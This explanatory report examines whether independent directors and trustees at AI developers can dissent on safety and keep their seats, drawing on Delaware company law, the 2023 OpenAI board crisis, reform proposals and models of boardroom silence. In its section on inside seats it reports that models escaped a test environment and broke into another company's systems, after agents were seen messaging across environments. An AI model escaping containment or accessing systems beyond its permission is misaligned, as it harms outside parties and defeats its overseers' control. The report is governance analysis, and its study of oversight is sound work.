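# Whether independent directors can dissent on AI safety and stay on the board

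## What an independent director is and how one can dissent

An independent director is a board member who is not an employee or manager of the company and has no tie to it that seems likely to sway their decisions. Shareholders rely on these directors to watch the executives. Some AI companies have given the role a second purpose through safety seats, which are board seats, committee chairs or trustee posts whose holders should put AI safety before profit. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. At Anthropic, the maker of Claude, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company elects most of the directors.

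Independent directors will sometimes disagree with management. Whether they can oppose management openly, stay on the board and change the outcome depends at least as much on ordinary company law as on anything specific to AI.

### What a board decides

A board of directors has final authority over a company, except on a few matters, such as mergers, that also need a shareholder vote. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all Delaware corporations. Delaware's central rule, in the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, is that the board either manages the company or directs those who do. At large companies, the board directs executives, who run the business from day to day, and meets only occasionally. Meta's board met eight times in 2025, according to the company's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document a company sends to shareholders before their annual vote.

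*The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to its company law, lists long-term plans, strategy, and the hiring and firing of executives among the board's decisions. Delaware law does not require a board vote before a company releases an AI model. The directors consider a release only if the company's own rules require them to, or if an executive or a director raises it. Without a board vote, a director cannot dissent by voting against the release.

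Dismissing the chief executive is the strongest power a board has, and Delaware courts protect it. In 2015, a judge struck down a company bylaw that let shareholders remove executives because it interfered with one of the directors' most important functions, as the law firm Hodgson Russ explains in *Gorman v. Salamone*. Shareholders can remove executives only if the company's charter, its founding document, expressly grants them that power.

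Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, more than half of all directors must attend a board meeting, and more than half of those attending must vote in favour for a decision to pass. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can carry a decision. A lone dissenter loses, with some exceptions. Acting in writing, without a meeting, ordinarily requires every director's consent, so one refusal is enough to force a meeting. A charter can also give one director more votes than another. And a board can delegate most of its powers to a committee, which decides by its own majority, so a dissenter on a committee of three needs only one ally to win a vote there.

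### The duties of care and loyalty

Directors owe the company and its shareholders two main duties. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before deciding and, according to *The Delaware Way*, to review critically what management tells them. Directors breach this duty only through gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful person would do, and a charter can free them from paying damages even then. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit and keep their own interests out of their decisions, and no charter can waive liability for breaching it. It also forbids directors from having the company break the law to make money and requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for complying with the law.

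Courts rarely second-guess a board that has met these duties. Under the business judgment rule, a decision stands if most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted with due care and in good faith, even if the decision turns out badly. The rule can protect a majority that holds back a profitable AI model for more testing as well as one that releases it early. An outvoted director who merely thinks the decision is reckless has little basis for a lawsuit.

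OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This duty gives a safety-minded director a stronger basis for arguing in the boardroom, but it doesn't give them an extra vote.

### What counts as independence

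Delaware courts test a director's independence mainly when someone challenges a particular deal. Under the Delaware Code, a director is "disinterested" if they are not a party to the deal, have no material interest in it, and have no material family, financial, professional or employment relationship with anyone who has such an interest. If a company is listed on a stock exchange and its board has found that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, the law presumes that the director is disinterested in any deal to which they are not a party. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overturn that presumption. Being nominated by someone who stands to gain from the deal is not by itself evidence against the director.

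Meta's board classed 11 of its 12 nominees in 2026 as independent, all but Mark Zuckerberg, the founder and chief executive. One of the eleven, Peggy Alford, was chief financial officer of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Zuckerberg and his wife, from 2017 to 2019. According to Meta, Alford now chairs the only committee that can recommend nominees to the board. None of this breaks a rule, and it isn't evidence that Alford would defer to Zuckerberg. But directors classed as independent can differ widely in how close they are to management, and the classification doesn't show whether they understand AI safety or care about it. Dissent doesn't prove independence either, because a director may oppose management on behalf of a rival investor or out of a grudge.

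### Forms of dissent, from mildest to strongest

Dissent is a director's open opposition to management or to the board majority. It usually begins more mildly, with questions such as who tested the model, for how long, and what they found. Asking doesn't commit the director to a position, but it can delay a decision, because executives may prefer to come back with better answers than to press on.

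A recorded objection goes further because it appears in the minutes. In some states that record has legal force. Under the South Dakota Legislature's *Director presence assent to action taken*, a director who attends a meeting counts as having agreed to whatever the board did there unless they object at the start to holding the meeting, have their dissent or abstention entered in the minutes, or deliver written notice of it before the meeting ends or immediately afterwards. A director who voted in favour cannot use these exceptions later. The Arizona Legislature's *Quorum and voting* contains the same presumption. Delaware's section on boards does not, but the minutes are still the natural place to look for who opposed what.

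Where a decision needs a majority of the directors present, as it does by default in Delaware and Arizona, an abstention has the same effect on the result as a vote against. If nine directors attend and four vote for a release, three vote against and two abstain, the release fails because it needed five votes. By voting against, a director also states a position, which colleagues and executives will remember.

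A company's confidentiality and media rules can restrict directors from criticising it publicly. Meta's *Corporate Governance Guidelines* (2025) bar directors from speaking to the media about the company without approval from its communications team, and require them to keep confidential any non-public information they receive as directors. A director who wanted to warn the public about an unreleased model would therefore need the company's permission.

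In a protest resignation, a director leaves over a disagreement and states the reason. Nobody can prevent this, and a Delaware director may resign at any time by written or electronic notice. The resignation takes effect on delivery unless the notice sets a later date or condition. A director who resigns loses their vote and their access to board papers.

A vote to remove the chief executive is the strongest of these steps, and the only one that has no effect unless a majority of directors support it. A director acting alone can question, object, abstain, vote no, speak out or resign.

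### How a director loses a seat

Directors can lose their seats against their will in three ways. Someone with removal power, the legal right to end a term early, can remove the director. The people who choose candidates can decline to renominate the director when the term ends. Or colleagues, executives and investors can make staying so unpleasant or pointless that the director resigns.

In an ordinary Delaware company with shareholders, directors cannot remove one another. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* describes *Kurtz v. Holbrook*, a 2010 case in which the court restated that rule and struck down a proposed bylaw to shrink the board. Holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director without giving a reason. By default, though, they need cause if the board is staggered, meaning that only some seats come up for election each year. If the charter gives one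 class of shares its own seats, as at both OpenAI and Anthropic, only that class can remove the directors in those seats without cause.

| Kind of company | Who can remove a director early | Who decides on another term | Likely sources of pressure to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company, many shareholders | Holders of a majority of votes | The board usually proposes candidates; shareholders elect them | Fellow directors, the chief executive, large investors |
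| Founder-controlled company | The founder, if they hold most votes | The board proposes; the founder's votes settle the election | The founder |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders, or the class of shares that elected the director | The same holders | Investors, executives, whoever owns the special shares |
| Nonprofit | The members, or fellow directors where the nonprofit's rules say so | Often the board itself | Fellow directors, donors, staff |

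Meta is the clearest founder-controlled case among the large AI developers. Each founder share carries ten votes, so Zuckerberg owns about 14 percent of the company but has nearly 60 percent of the votes, according to the Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic congregation active in shareholder campaigns. That makes him a controlling holder, someone with enough votes to decide who sits on the board. Every director stands for election each year while his class of shares holds most of the votes, and under the guidelines, Meta will stagger its board only once that majority is gone. The board alone appoints the chief executive, and executives serve at its discretion, so the directors could formally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he has the votes to replace them if they did.

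A nonprofit has no shareholders. The Delaware Code gives their role to its members unless the charter provides otherwise. In many nonprofits the directors are the only members, so they elect and remove one another. Investors then can't vote out a director who dissents, but the colleagues that director disagreed with can.

Pressure to leave requires no legal power and is the hardest of the three to see from outside, because the record shows only a resignation. A director has some legal room to resist it, but *The Delaware Way* counts unreasonable action to keep one's own seat as a breach of loyalty.

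### Three questions about any act of dissent

Discussions of dissenting directors tend to conflate whether the dissenter stays on the board, whether the dissent changes the decision, and whether anyone outside the company learns of the dissent.

Whether a dissenting director keeps the seat, changes the outcome or informs the public are separate questions. A director who votes against a release, loses eight to one and wins another term has kept the seat without changing the outcome, and the public may never hear of the vote. Another director may ask an awkward question that leads the chief executive to add a month of testing, which changes the outcome without a dissenting vote. A director who resigns in protest gives up the seat and may inform the public while the company carries on as before. At OpenAI in November 2023, four directors voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and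 the decision became public. Within days Altman was back and three of the four were leaving the board.

Any one of these could make a safety seat worth having. A director who stays for years but never changes a decision is a weak check. If a director stops a dangerous release and loses the seat a month later, they have done the job once, but a successor will face the next decision.

### How common board-level safety oversight is

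Few AI companies publicly commit to giving their boards a role in safety that a dissenting director could use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation SaferAI, assessed the frameworks of twelve developers. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The researchers scored each company from 0 to 100 percent on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

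OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver scored 90 percent on the criterion for a board-level risk committee. Anthropic scored 25 percent, and the other nine companies scored 10 or less. OpenAI's framework lets its safety committee see the company's processes and demand reports, and lets the board reverse management's decisions. Naver's leaves the final decision to the board or its risk management committee. Under Anthropic's, the board approves the policy and receives reports on models' capabilities and safeguards, but the framework names no risk committee. On a separate criterion for an oversight body outside the board, Anthropic scored 75 percent for its trust, Google DeepMind scored 10, and the rest scored zero. Stelling and colleagues found that in most of the frameworks, the chief executive keeps substantial discretion over whether to proceed with a model.

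These scores measure published commitments, not conduct, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than its commitments. xAI released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results. Anthropic's score is based on the May 2025 version of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026. Meta was among the nine companies at 10 percent or below, yet its board had set up two relevant committees in June 2025. One is an audit and privacy committee whose remit includes compliance in generative AI. The other is a risk and strategy committee, which met twice that year. Meta lists that committee's duties as covering strategic priorities, new lines of business and the balance between growth and risk, and does not mention catastrophic harm from AI.

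## The main views on whether a safety-minded director can be a check

OpenAI and Anthropic both give people outside management some formal power that they could use for safety, and both have explained why. Critics reply that investors, staff and chief executives can defeat that power, though they disagree about what would work better. The four main views are that a safety-minded director can be an effective check, that such a director can't be and governments must step in, that the outcome depends on the rules governing the board seat, and that open dissent does a board more harm than good.

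### An inside seat works

In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model's release. From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. He later founded a nonprofit alignment research group and advised the US government on evaluating advanced models. The Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and wrote that its governance is stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions".

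The first argument for such a seat is that a director can ask questions before something goes wrong, while outsiders usually learn of a dangerous model or a failed test afterward. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed AI agents in separate test environments exchanging messages as early as May, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure. A director who had heard about the messages in May could have asked for a halt two months before the public knew of a problem. The coalition could not establish whether the committee had heard about them.

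The case also assumes that a director can act on what they learn and that one company's choices make a difference. Christiano (2026) defended the second assumption in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He argued that developers can reduce risk on their own by slowing development where necessary, publishing evidence about risks and safeguards, and working towards shared standards.

Christiano made more modest claims for the seat than the Foundation did. He put the chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He believes that doing so would take coordination within and between countries. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it chose to, and he described the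 move as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of its safety practices. He also asked others to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, which suggests he does not think an inside seat is enough.

Anthropic gives a different reason for its trust, whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped design the trust, explain that reason in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They wrote that Anthropic's founders believe AI may soon become immensely powerful and that laws do not yet constrain its developers as they constrain other powerful industries. The founders also believe that a company can lead on safety only if it leads in technology and sales. They therefore wanted a legal structure that would hold the company to its mission while letting investors profit.

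On this account, the trustees can act as a check because they gain nothing from a fast release. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements that insulate them from any financial interest in the company, so that they can balance the public's interests against the stockholders'. When the national security expert Richard Fontaine became a trustee, Anthropic said that the trustees also advise the board and executives on reducing AI's risks. They may request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, but the company may refuse in some cases, for instance to protect customers' confidential information.

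A trustee with no financial stake has one less reason to stay silent, but may still lack the technical knowledge or the will to object. Stockholders, who do have a financial stake, can also change the trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees, a provision that Morley and colleagues call a failsafe. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic has not shown the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. More recently, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's share-offering documents that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

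### An inside seat fails, so governments must act

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023. Six months later, they drew a general lesson from their time there in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board* (Toner and McCauley, 2024), an article for The Economist.

They thought that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI. It began as a nonprofit with a mission to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. When it needed more capital, it created a for-profit subsidiary, but the nonprofit stayed in charge, and its board had a mandate to uphold the mission. They wrote that self-governance failed even there because it "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives", which affects every developer. Since those incentives will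 not always match the public good, they argued, governments must start building effective regulation now.

The article's argument is weakest where it generalizes from OpenAI to all companies. That generalization holds only if profit pressure defeated the board and OpenAI's structure was the strongest available. Someone who blames the directors' tactics, or the lack of a particular protection, can accept every fact in the article and still reject its conclusion.

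Staff loyalty also makes the argument harder to dismiss. The law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) recount in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs, unless Altman returned and the board resigned. A board that dismisses a chief executive cannot stop employees from leaving, and if an AI company's researchers leave, the board has little left to govern.

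The other pressure is control of information, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows about a company from the chief executive. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) quotes a podcast interview in which Toner called the chief executive the board's "main conduit to the company" and said that a board that cannot trust that person's word is in an impossible position. She also said that she and her colleagues learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. If so, the directors saw nothing then that outsiders could not see, which undercuts the main premise of the case for inside seats. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), thought this single omission forgivable because nobody expected the launch to matter much, but he was troubled by the pattern of withheld information that Toner described.

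Toner proposed checks from outside the company. In a TED talk in April 2024, the month before the article, she called for independent auditors to examine AI companies' work and for a system for reporting incidents, according to OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies*. Several legal scholars had reached a similar conclusion. Within a week of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023), in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation*, argued that a society that wants to slow the spread of AI will need government regulation to do it. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI’s Social Purpose?*, argued that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI showed how hard it is for a company's planners to commit it to an enforceable social purpose. He warned that policymakers who rely on companies to regulate themselves could be making a fatal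 mistake.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, had the same doubt about OpenAI's present structure. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under the nonprofit's control, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware won concessions on safety. Weissman called that control "illusory", as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reported. He expected the nonprofit to behave like a corporate foundation serving the company's interests, and saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

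Weissman argued from the nonprofit's record, which shows more intervention than he suggested. The nonprofit's board tried to impose its judgment when it dismissed Altman, although the attempt failed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has since testified that the committee twice formally requested that a model be delayed and met no pushback. The committee can also have influence without acting, if executives delay a release because they expect it to object. That effect is very hard to see from outside, so a lack of recorded interventions does not settle whether the committee is a check.

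Even if safety-minded directors fail as a check, the conclusion that governments must act also depends on assuming that governments can and will do better. An essay on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, questions that assumption, arguing that AI's unusual and potentially catastrophic risks make conventional regulation hard and that governments eager for AI's power may have little incentive to restrain it. The essay also criticises ordinary for-profit companies, whose directors work under a norm of maximising shareholders' wealth. On that reasoning, unusual company structures are worth considering because the alternatives are also weak.

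### Taylor and Summers's reply

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined OpenAI's board under the agreement that brought Altman back. Four days after Toner and McCauley's article, Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist, rejecting the former directors' account of events. Mowshowitz reproduces the reply at length.

Taylor and Summers relied mainly on an external review, which they had commissioned as their first step on the board. WilmerHale lawyers conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley, and went through more than 30,000 documents. The review found that the decision to dismiss Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and business partners. Taylor and Summers added that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in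 six months of almost daily contact. They regretted that Toner kept returning to matters the review had already examined.

The reply bears more on whether Altman deserved dismissal than on whether a company can govern itself against its own profit motive. It also largely does not address Toner's central complaint, that Altman misled the board. Mowshowitz pointed out that none of the concerns the review ruled out covers that complaint. According to OpenAI's own summary of the review, the old board acted within its broad discretion, though Altman's conduct did not mandate removal. Altman's openness with the new directors is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, because a chief executive who has just survived a dismissal has good reason to be forthcoming with the people who replaced his opponents.

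The review raises a problem for using 2023 as a test of dissent on safety. If the dispute was about honesty, the board's defeat shows what can happen to directors who oppose a popular chief executive, but it is weaker evidence about a director who opposes releasing a particular model because of test results.

Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025 after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025). Taylor chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the public benefit corporation that runs the business.

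### The rules around the seat decide

Some observers think the problem with inside seats is their design, which the law can improve. Fan and Nguyen compared the structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI and concluded that inventing new kinds of company had served safety poorly. They pointed to May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team working on controlling future AI systems, resigned after several other safety staff had left. Fan and Nguyen reasoned that a company's governance structure is ineffective if people hired to make AI safe keep leaving because the company does not act on their concerns.

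Fan and Nguyen instead propose that states amend their corporate law to require every AI startup to have an AI safety committee, modeled on the standing board committees that publicly traded companies have for auditing, pay and the nomination of directors. Those committees are subject to rules about their members' independence and, on the audit committee, financial expertise. The AI safety committee would have three members, all independent directors and all experts in AI safety, from universities, AI laboratories or other companies. It would track the risks of the company's AI with help from inside and outside experts, recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic safety audits and set up a structure for holding management to the framework. Fan and Nguyen concede that this would cost young companies money they need for building models, but think the danger is large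 enough to justify it.

Such a committee would make dissent easier, because a director who asks awkward questions about a model would be doing the committee's regular work, alongside two colleagues able to judge the answers. But the duties Fan and Nguyen list are to review, audit and recommend, and do not include a veto over releases. Fan and Nguyen also don't say who could remove a member. They suggest finding candidates through a list on the website of the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of the investors whose money the committee might put at risk. The comparison with auditing is imperfect too, because an audit committee can check a company's accounts against settled standards, and AI safety has no standards as settled.

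Not For Private Gain, a coalition whose members include a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from two advocacy groups, started from existing rules. Its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the concessions a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, especially the nonprofit's power over safety decisions. The coalition then looked for ways that power could fail in practice.

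The coalition worried most that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, where they owe different duties to different people. If they were loyal mainly to the company, the nonprofit's right to appoint and dismiss the company's directors would have almost no effect. Two thirds of shareholders can also dismiss a company director, although they may remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The coalition also found that the nonprofit has a financial incentive for speed, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. This could bias the nonprofit's committee towards releasing a model.

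The statement named five things to watch for over the following year:

- whether directors on both boards keep their two sets of duties apart, and report how they do it;
- whether the nonprofit appoints a new independent director with relevant expertise;
- whether it hires a qualified chief executive of its own who is independent of the company, which would rule out Altman;
- whether the Safety and Security Committee gets full-time staff and outside experts, since part-time directors cannot oversee thousands of employees alone;
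- whether OpenAI publishes more about its decisions, including any private documents that define the committee's powers.

By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence of dedicated staff for overseeing the company, and the nonprofit still had no chief executive. The coalition also wanted OpenAI to disclose when and why the committee had delayed models, and how the company had told the committee about safety incidents. Christiano's appointment that month met part of what the coalition wanted, because he has relevant expertise and joined the company's board only as an observer, who attends meetings without a vote.

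Weissman and the coalition assessed the same agreement within weeks of each other. Weissman judged the nonprofit by what it had done, while the coalition considered what it could do if it had staff, information and directors with no competing loyalties. The coalition's position is easier to test, because one can check whether most of the five items on its list have happened. But a company could satisfy all five and still have a committee that never objects.

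### Open dissent harms a board

The remaining position is less often set out in full, but there is a serious case for it. The first argument is about candour. Executives bring bad news to a board early only if they trust the directors to keep it private, and directors change their minds more readily when outsiders aren't tracking their positions. A safety team that has found an embarrassing fault would rather report it to a discreet board than to one whose members talk to journalists. A director who draws attention to a problem by going public may therefore cause executives to hide the next one.

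Dissenters can also be wrong. A director works part-time and sees incomplete evidence, and the majority may have weighed the same test results and reached a better conclusion. Some dissenters act from self-interest. Outsiders can seldom tell a sound warning from a mistaken or self-serving one, because the evidence they would need is confidential.

Another view is based on the duty of loyalty to the company. On this view, a director who loses a vote and then attacks the decision in public damages the company to reopen an argument that the board has properly settled. Meta's rule against unapproved media comments by directors puts the same idea into company policy. A director who cannot accept a decision may resign, but should not campaign against it while on the board.

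Critics of OpenAI's old board also argue that failed dissent can leave safety weaker than before. City Journal called the directors naive for assuming they could easily replace Altman, and argued that a board answerable only to "humanity" answers to nothing beyond its own "moral hunches". Citing Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, it described how investors balked at funding a company that could destroy itself so easily, and how Altman then set out to root out effective altruists, members of a movement often concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. If that is right, the revolt left later dissenters with fewer likely allies. At the time, social media users described the board in terms such as "hopelessly idealistic", according to IMD, a Swiss business school, and OpenAI's employees told the directors in their letter that they were incapable of overseeing the company.

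Yet some of the sharpest criticism of the 2023 board was that it said too little. According to Mowshowitz, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought the directors meant well and that their decision was wrong but not unreasonable. But Achiam thought that, having dismissed Altman, they owed employees and everyone else with a stake in the company a clear and convincing explanation. Mowshowitz agreed, and thought the attempt was bound to fail without one. Toner has said that the directors concealed their plans because they feared how Altman would respond. Secrecy may have made the dismissal possible, but it became very hard to defend because the directors didn't explain it afterwards.

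The argument from candour is strongest against public statements about confidential matters and much weaker against questions in a meeting, recorded objections and dissenting votes, all of which can stay inside the boardroom. Confidentiality protects executives who mislead a board as well as those who confide in it. What counts as damage also depends on the company. When directors of OpenAI Group decide on safety and security, they must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, so a fall in the company's value does not by itself make an objection disloyal.

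### Where the views part on the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much commercial harm a safer release is worth. Four parts of it are about facts:

- **Do directors who dissent lose their seats?** The answer may depend on whether the director objects privately or in public.
- **Does a resignation inform anyone?** Those who would have an outvoted director leave treat resignation as an honourable way out. It works as a warning only if the director gives the real reason and someone outside can act on it.
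- **Can a board use a formal power against the wishes of staff and investors?** Toner and McCauley's conclusion depends on the answer being no, at least reliably. The Safety and Security Committee's authority to halt a release depends on its being yes.
- **Do protections change what directors do?** Fan and Nguyen and the Not For Private Gain coalition both expect better rules and resources to produce better oversight. Directors might instead stay as quiet as before, with more staff and a longer list of powers.

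## Why directors keep quiet, and how often boards oppose management

A director who doubts the chief executive has to decide whether to speak up without knowing how many colleagues share the doubt. Speaking up may settle the matter if most of them do, but if few do, the director loses the argument and annoys the chief executive. Economists have used models of this choice to explain how a board can unanimously back a chief executive whom most of its members privately think is failing.

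### Warther's model

Warther (1998), in *Board effectiveness and board dissent*, built an early model of this kind. The board has two members, who each receive private information about how good the chief executive is. If only one of them opposes the chief executive, the chief executive can eject that director.

A director with bad news about the chief executive therefore takes a risk by objecting. If the other director has bad news too, they can act together, but otherwise the critic stands alone and may lose the seat. Staying silent keeps the seat but may leave a poor manager in charge. The other director reasons the same way, so both may vote for management while each privately hopes the other will object. The model predicts that directors will be reluctant to oppose management and that votes will often be unanimous in its favour.

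By this reasoning, directors oppose a chief executive when the news is so bad that each expects the others to have seen it too. Open opposition should therefore be rare and should come from several directors at once, perhaps after a long run of unanimous votes.

The prediction assumes that the chief executive can get rid of critics, which was reasonable for large American companies at the time. *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* (Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu, 2012) cites survey evidence that chief executives strongly influenced who joined their boards, and a 1997 news account of a prominent company that refused to renominate an outside director who had criticised management. Among AI developers, the assumption fits Meta best, because its founder controls the company. At the others, a chief executive needs help from shareholders or other directors to remove a critic.

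### A worked example

A small calculation, which is an illustration and not part of Warther's model, shows what the decision depends on. Let *q* be the chance that enough colleagues join the director, *b* the value to the director of winning, *c* the cost of speaking up and losing, and *d* the value of having the dissent known outside the company even though it failed. Staying silent counts as zero. The director speaks if

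*q·b* + (1 − *q*)·(*d* − *c*) > 0.

When *c* is larger than *d*, the director gains from speaking only if *q* is above (*c* − *d*) / (*b* + *c* − *d*). When *d* is larger than *c*, the director gains from speaking even when certain to lose.

| Situation | *b* | *c* | *d* | Director speaks if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing costs three times what winning is worth | 1 | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| The cost of losing falls | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
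| The cost stays high, but outsiders learn of the dissent | 1 | 3 | 1 | 67% |
| The cost stays high, but the director cares more about winning | 3 | 3 | 0 | 50% |

Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but a company can change each of them. Secure terms of office lower *c*, and disclosure can raise *d*. Choosing directors who care a great deal about safety raises *b*, which may be the main effect of appointing a safety researcher to a board.

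The chance *q* is different because it depends on what the other directors do. Suppose three directors all think a model is unsafe to release, but each needs to be 75 percent sure of support before speaking and puts the chance of support at 60 percent, so none of them speaks. One private conversation could change that, because a director who hears a colleague admit the same worry no longer has to guess.

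### Why larger boards can act late

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu extended the reasoning to boards of any size. In their model, each director forms a private impression of the chief executive that is right more often than not. The directors discuss the chief executive and then vote, and dismissal requires a majority. A director who votes for dismissal and loses is penalized, for example by not being renominated or by getting a reputation as a troublemaker. A director who criticizes the chief executive during the discussion faces the same penalty if the chief executive stays and finds out who said what. Directors also own shares, so keeping a bad chief executive costs them money.

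The outcome depends on how much a director expects to lose by speaking, relative to the loss from keeping a bad chief executive. Below a certain ratio, directors say what they think and the board makes good use of what they know. Above it, every director praises the chief executive and votes to keep them, regardless of what the director privately believes.

Suppose, for illustration, that a board has nine directors, that each director's impression of the chief executive is right 70 percent of the time, and that half of all possible chief executives are good. A director with a bad impression thinks the current chief executive is 70 percent likely to be bad, against 50 percent for a replacement, and puts the chance that a majority of the board has a bad impression at about 72 percent. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's formula, the limit is the odds of having a majority multiplied by the difference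 between the 70 and 50 percent chances of being bad: (0.72 / 0.28) × 0.20, or about 0.5. Once the expected loss from speaking is more than about half the loss from a bad chief executive, all nine directors vote to keep the person, even if all nine have a bad impression.

Secret ballots do not necessarily solve this because, as Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu point out, a chief executive who cannot identify the critics may try to replace the whole board. In their model, reducing the chance that the chief executive learns what directors said in the discussion helps more. This is an argument for letting directors meet without executives present.

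Public information about the company also affects whether directors speak. Bad public news makes criticism safer because each director is more confident that others will join. Good public news can silence directors who have private doubts, because they expect their colleagues to side with a chief executive who seems to be succeeding. This is a problem for AI safety because a developer's sales can grow quickly while its safety test results get worse, and a director who has seen the results may reasonably guess that colleagues are paying more attention to sales.

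Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu use the same mechanism to explain why boards often wait until a company has lost a lot of value before dismissing its chief executive. Waiting costs the directors money, but it gives public evidence time to accumulate, which makes them less likely to be defeated. At an ordinary business, the harm from delay is a lower share price. A director in a safety seat is supposed to act before there is public evidence of harm, when, according to their model, speaking up is most dangerous for the director.

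The model is about dismissing a chief executive, but its authors argue that it also applies to other yes-or-no decisions, such as a takeover, if the chief executive punishes dissenters less when they win the vote. Releasing an AI model could be such a decision.

In the model, owning shares gives directors a reason to speak, because a bad chief executive makes them poorer. However, it would give them a reason to stay quiet in a vote on a profitable but dangerous release. Directors and trustees without a stake avoid that temptation, but they also lack a financial motive to confront an incompetent chief executive, so they have to be moved by conviction or concern for their reputation.

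### Costs outside the company

Opposing management can hurt a director even if they keep their seat. In *Keeping Directors In Line*, Westphal and Khanna (2003) studied directors who had taken part in changes that gave boards more control over management. They found that these directors faced informal shunning, which they called social distancing, on the other boards where they served. Those who shunned them had not been on the losing side of the original dispute, but many had an interest in discouraging similar changes at their own companies. The study also examined whether a director's standing in the corporate elite affected the shunning, and whether being shunned deterred directors from backing such changes again.

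James Westphal and Ithai Stern later found a similar pattern in who gets board appointments. According to a summary by Emerald Group Publishing, they concluded that the most efficient way for directors to win more seats was to ingratiate themselves with the directors who control access to those seats and to avoid interfering in management's decisions. Directors who liked to monitor and control were very unlikely to become prominent. If so, a director who hopes for a career on boards has a reason to keep quiet that protections at any one company can't remove.

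These findings may apply less now. Chu and Davis (2016) found that American companies became less inclined to recruit well-connected directors in the 2000s. The small "inner circle" of people who sat on many boards disappeared, and companies became less connected to one another. A reputation for disloyalty probably spreads less widely as a result. It could still spread quickly among AI developers and their investors, who are few, though none of these studies covered them.

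Board Agenda's *Boardroom dissent* (2025) describes directors who hold back because they are close to the chief executive or to colleagues, or because they fear seeming difficult. New directors may feel they have not yet earned the right to object, which would be a particular problem for a safety expert who joins just before an important release.

### What board minutes record

Outsiders seldom see how directors vote. China is an exception because companies there must disclose independent directors' votes. Jiang, Wan and Zhao note that no comparable data are public in the United States. The best evidence on ordinary boardroom behaviour comes from Israel.

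For *What do Boards Really Do?* (2011), Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach obtained complete minutes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. The minutes recorded what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year at each company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv read all 4,758 pages and classified every item by hand.

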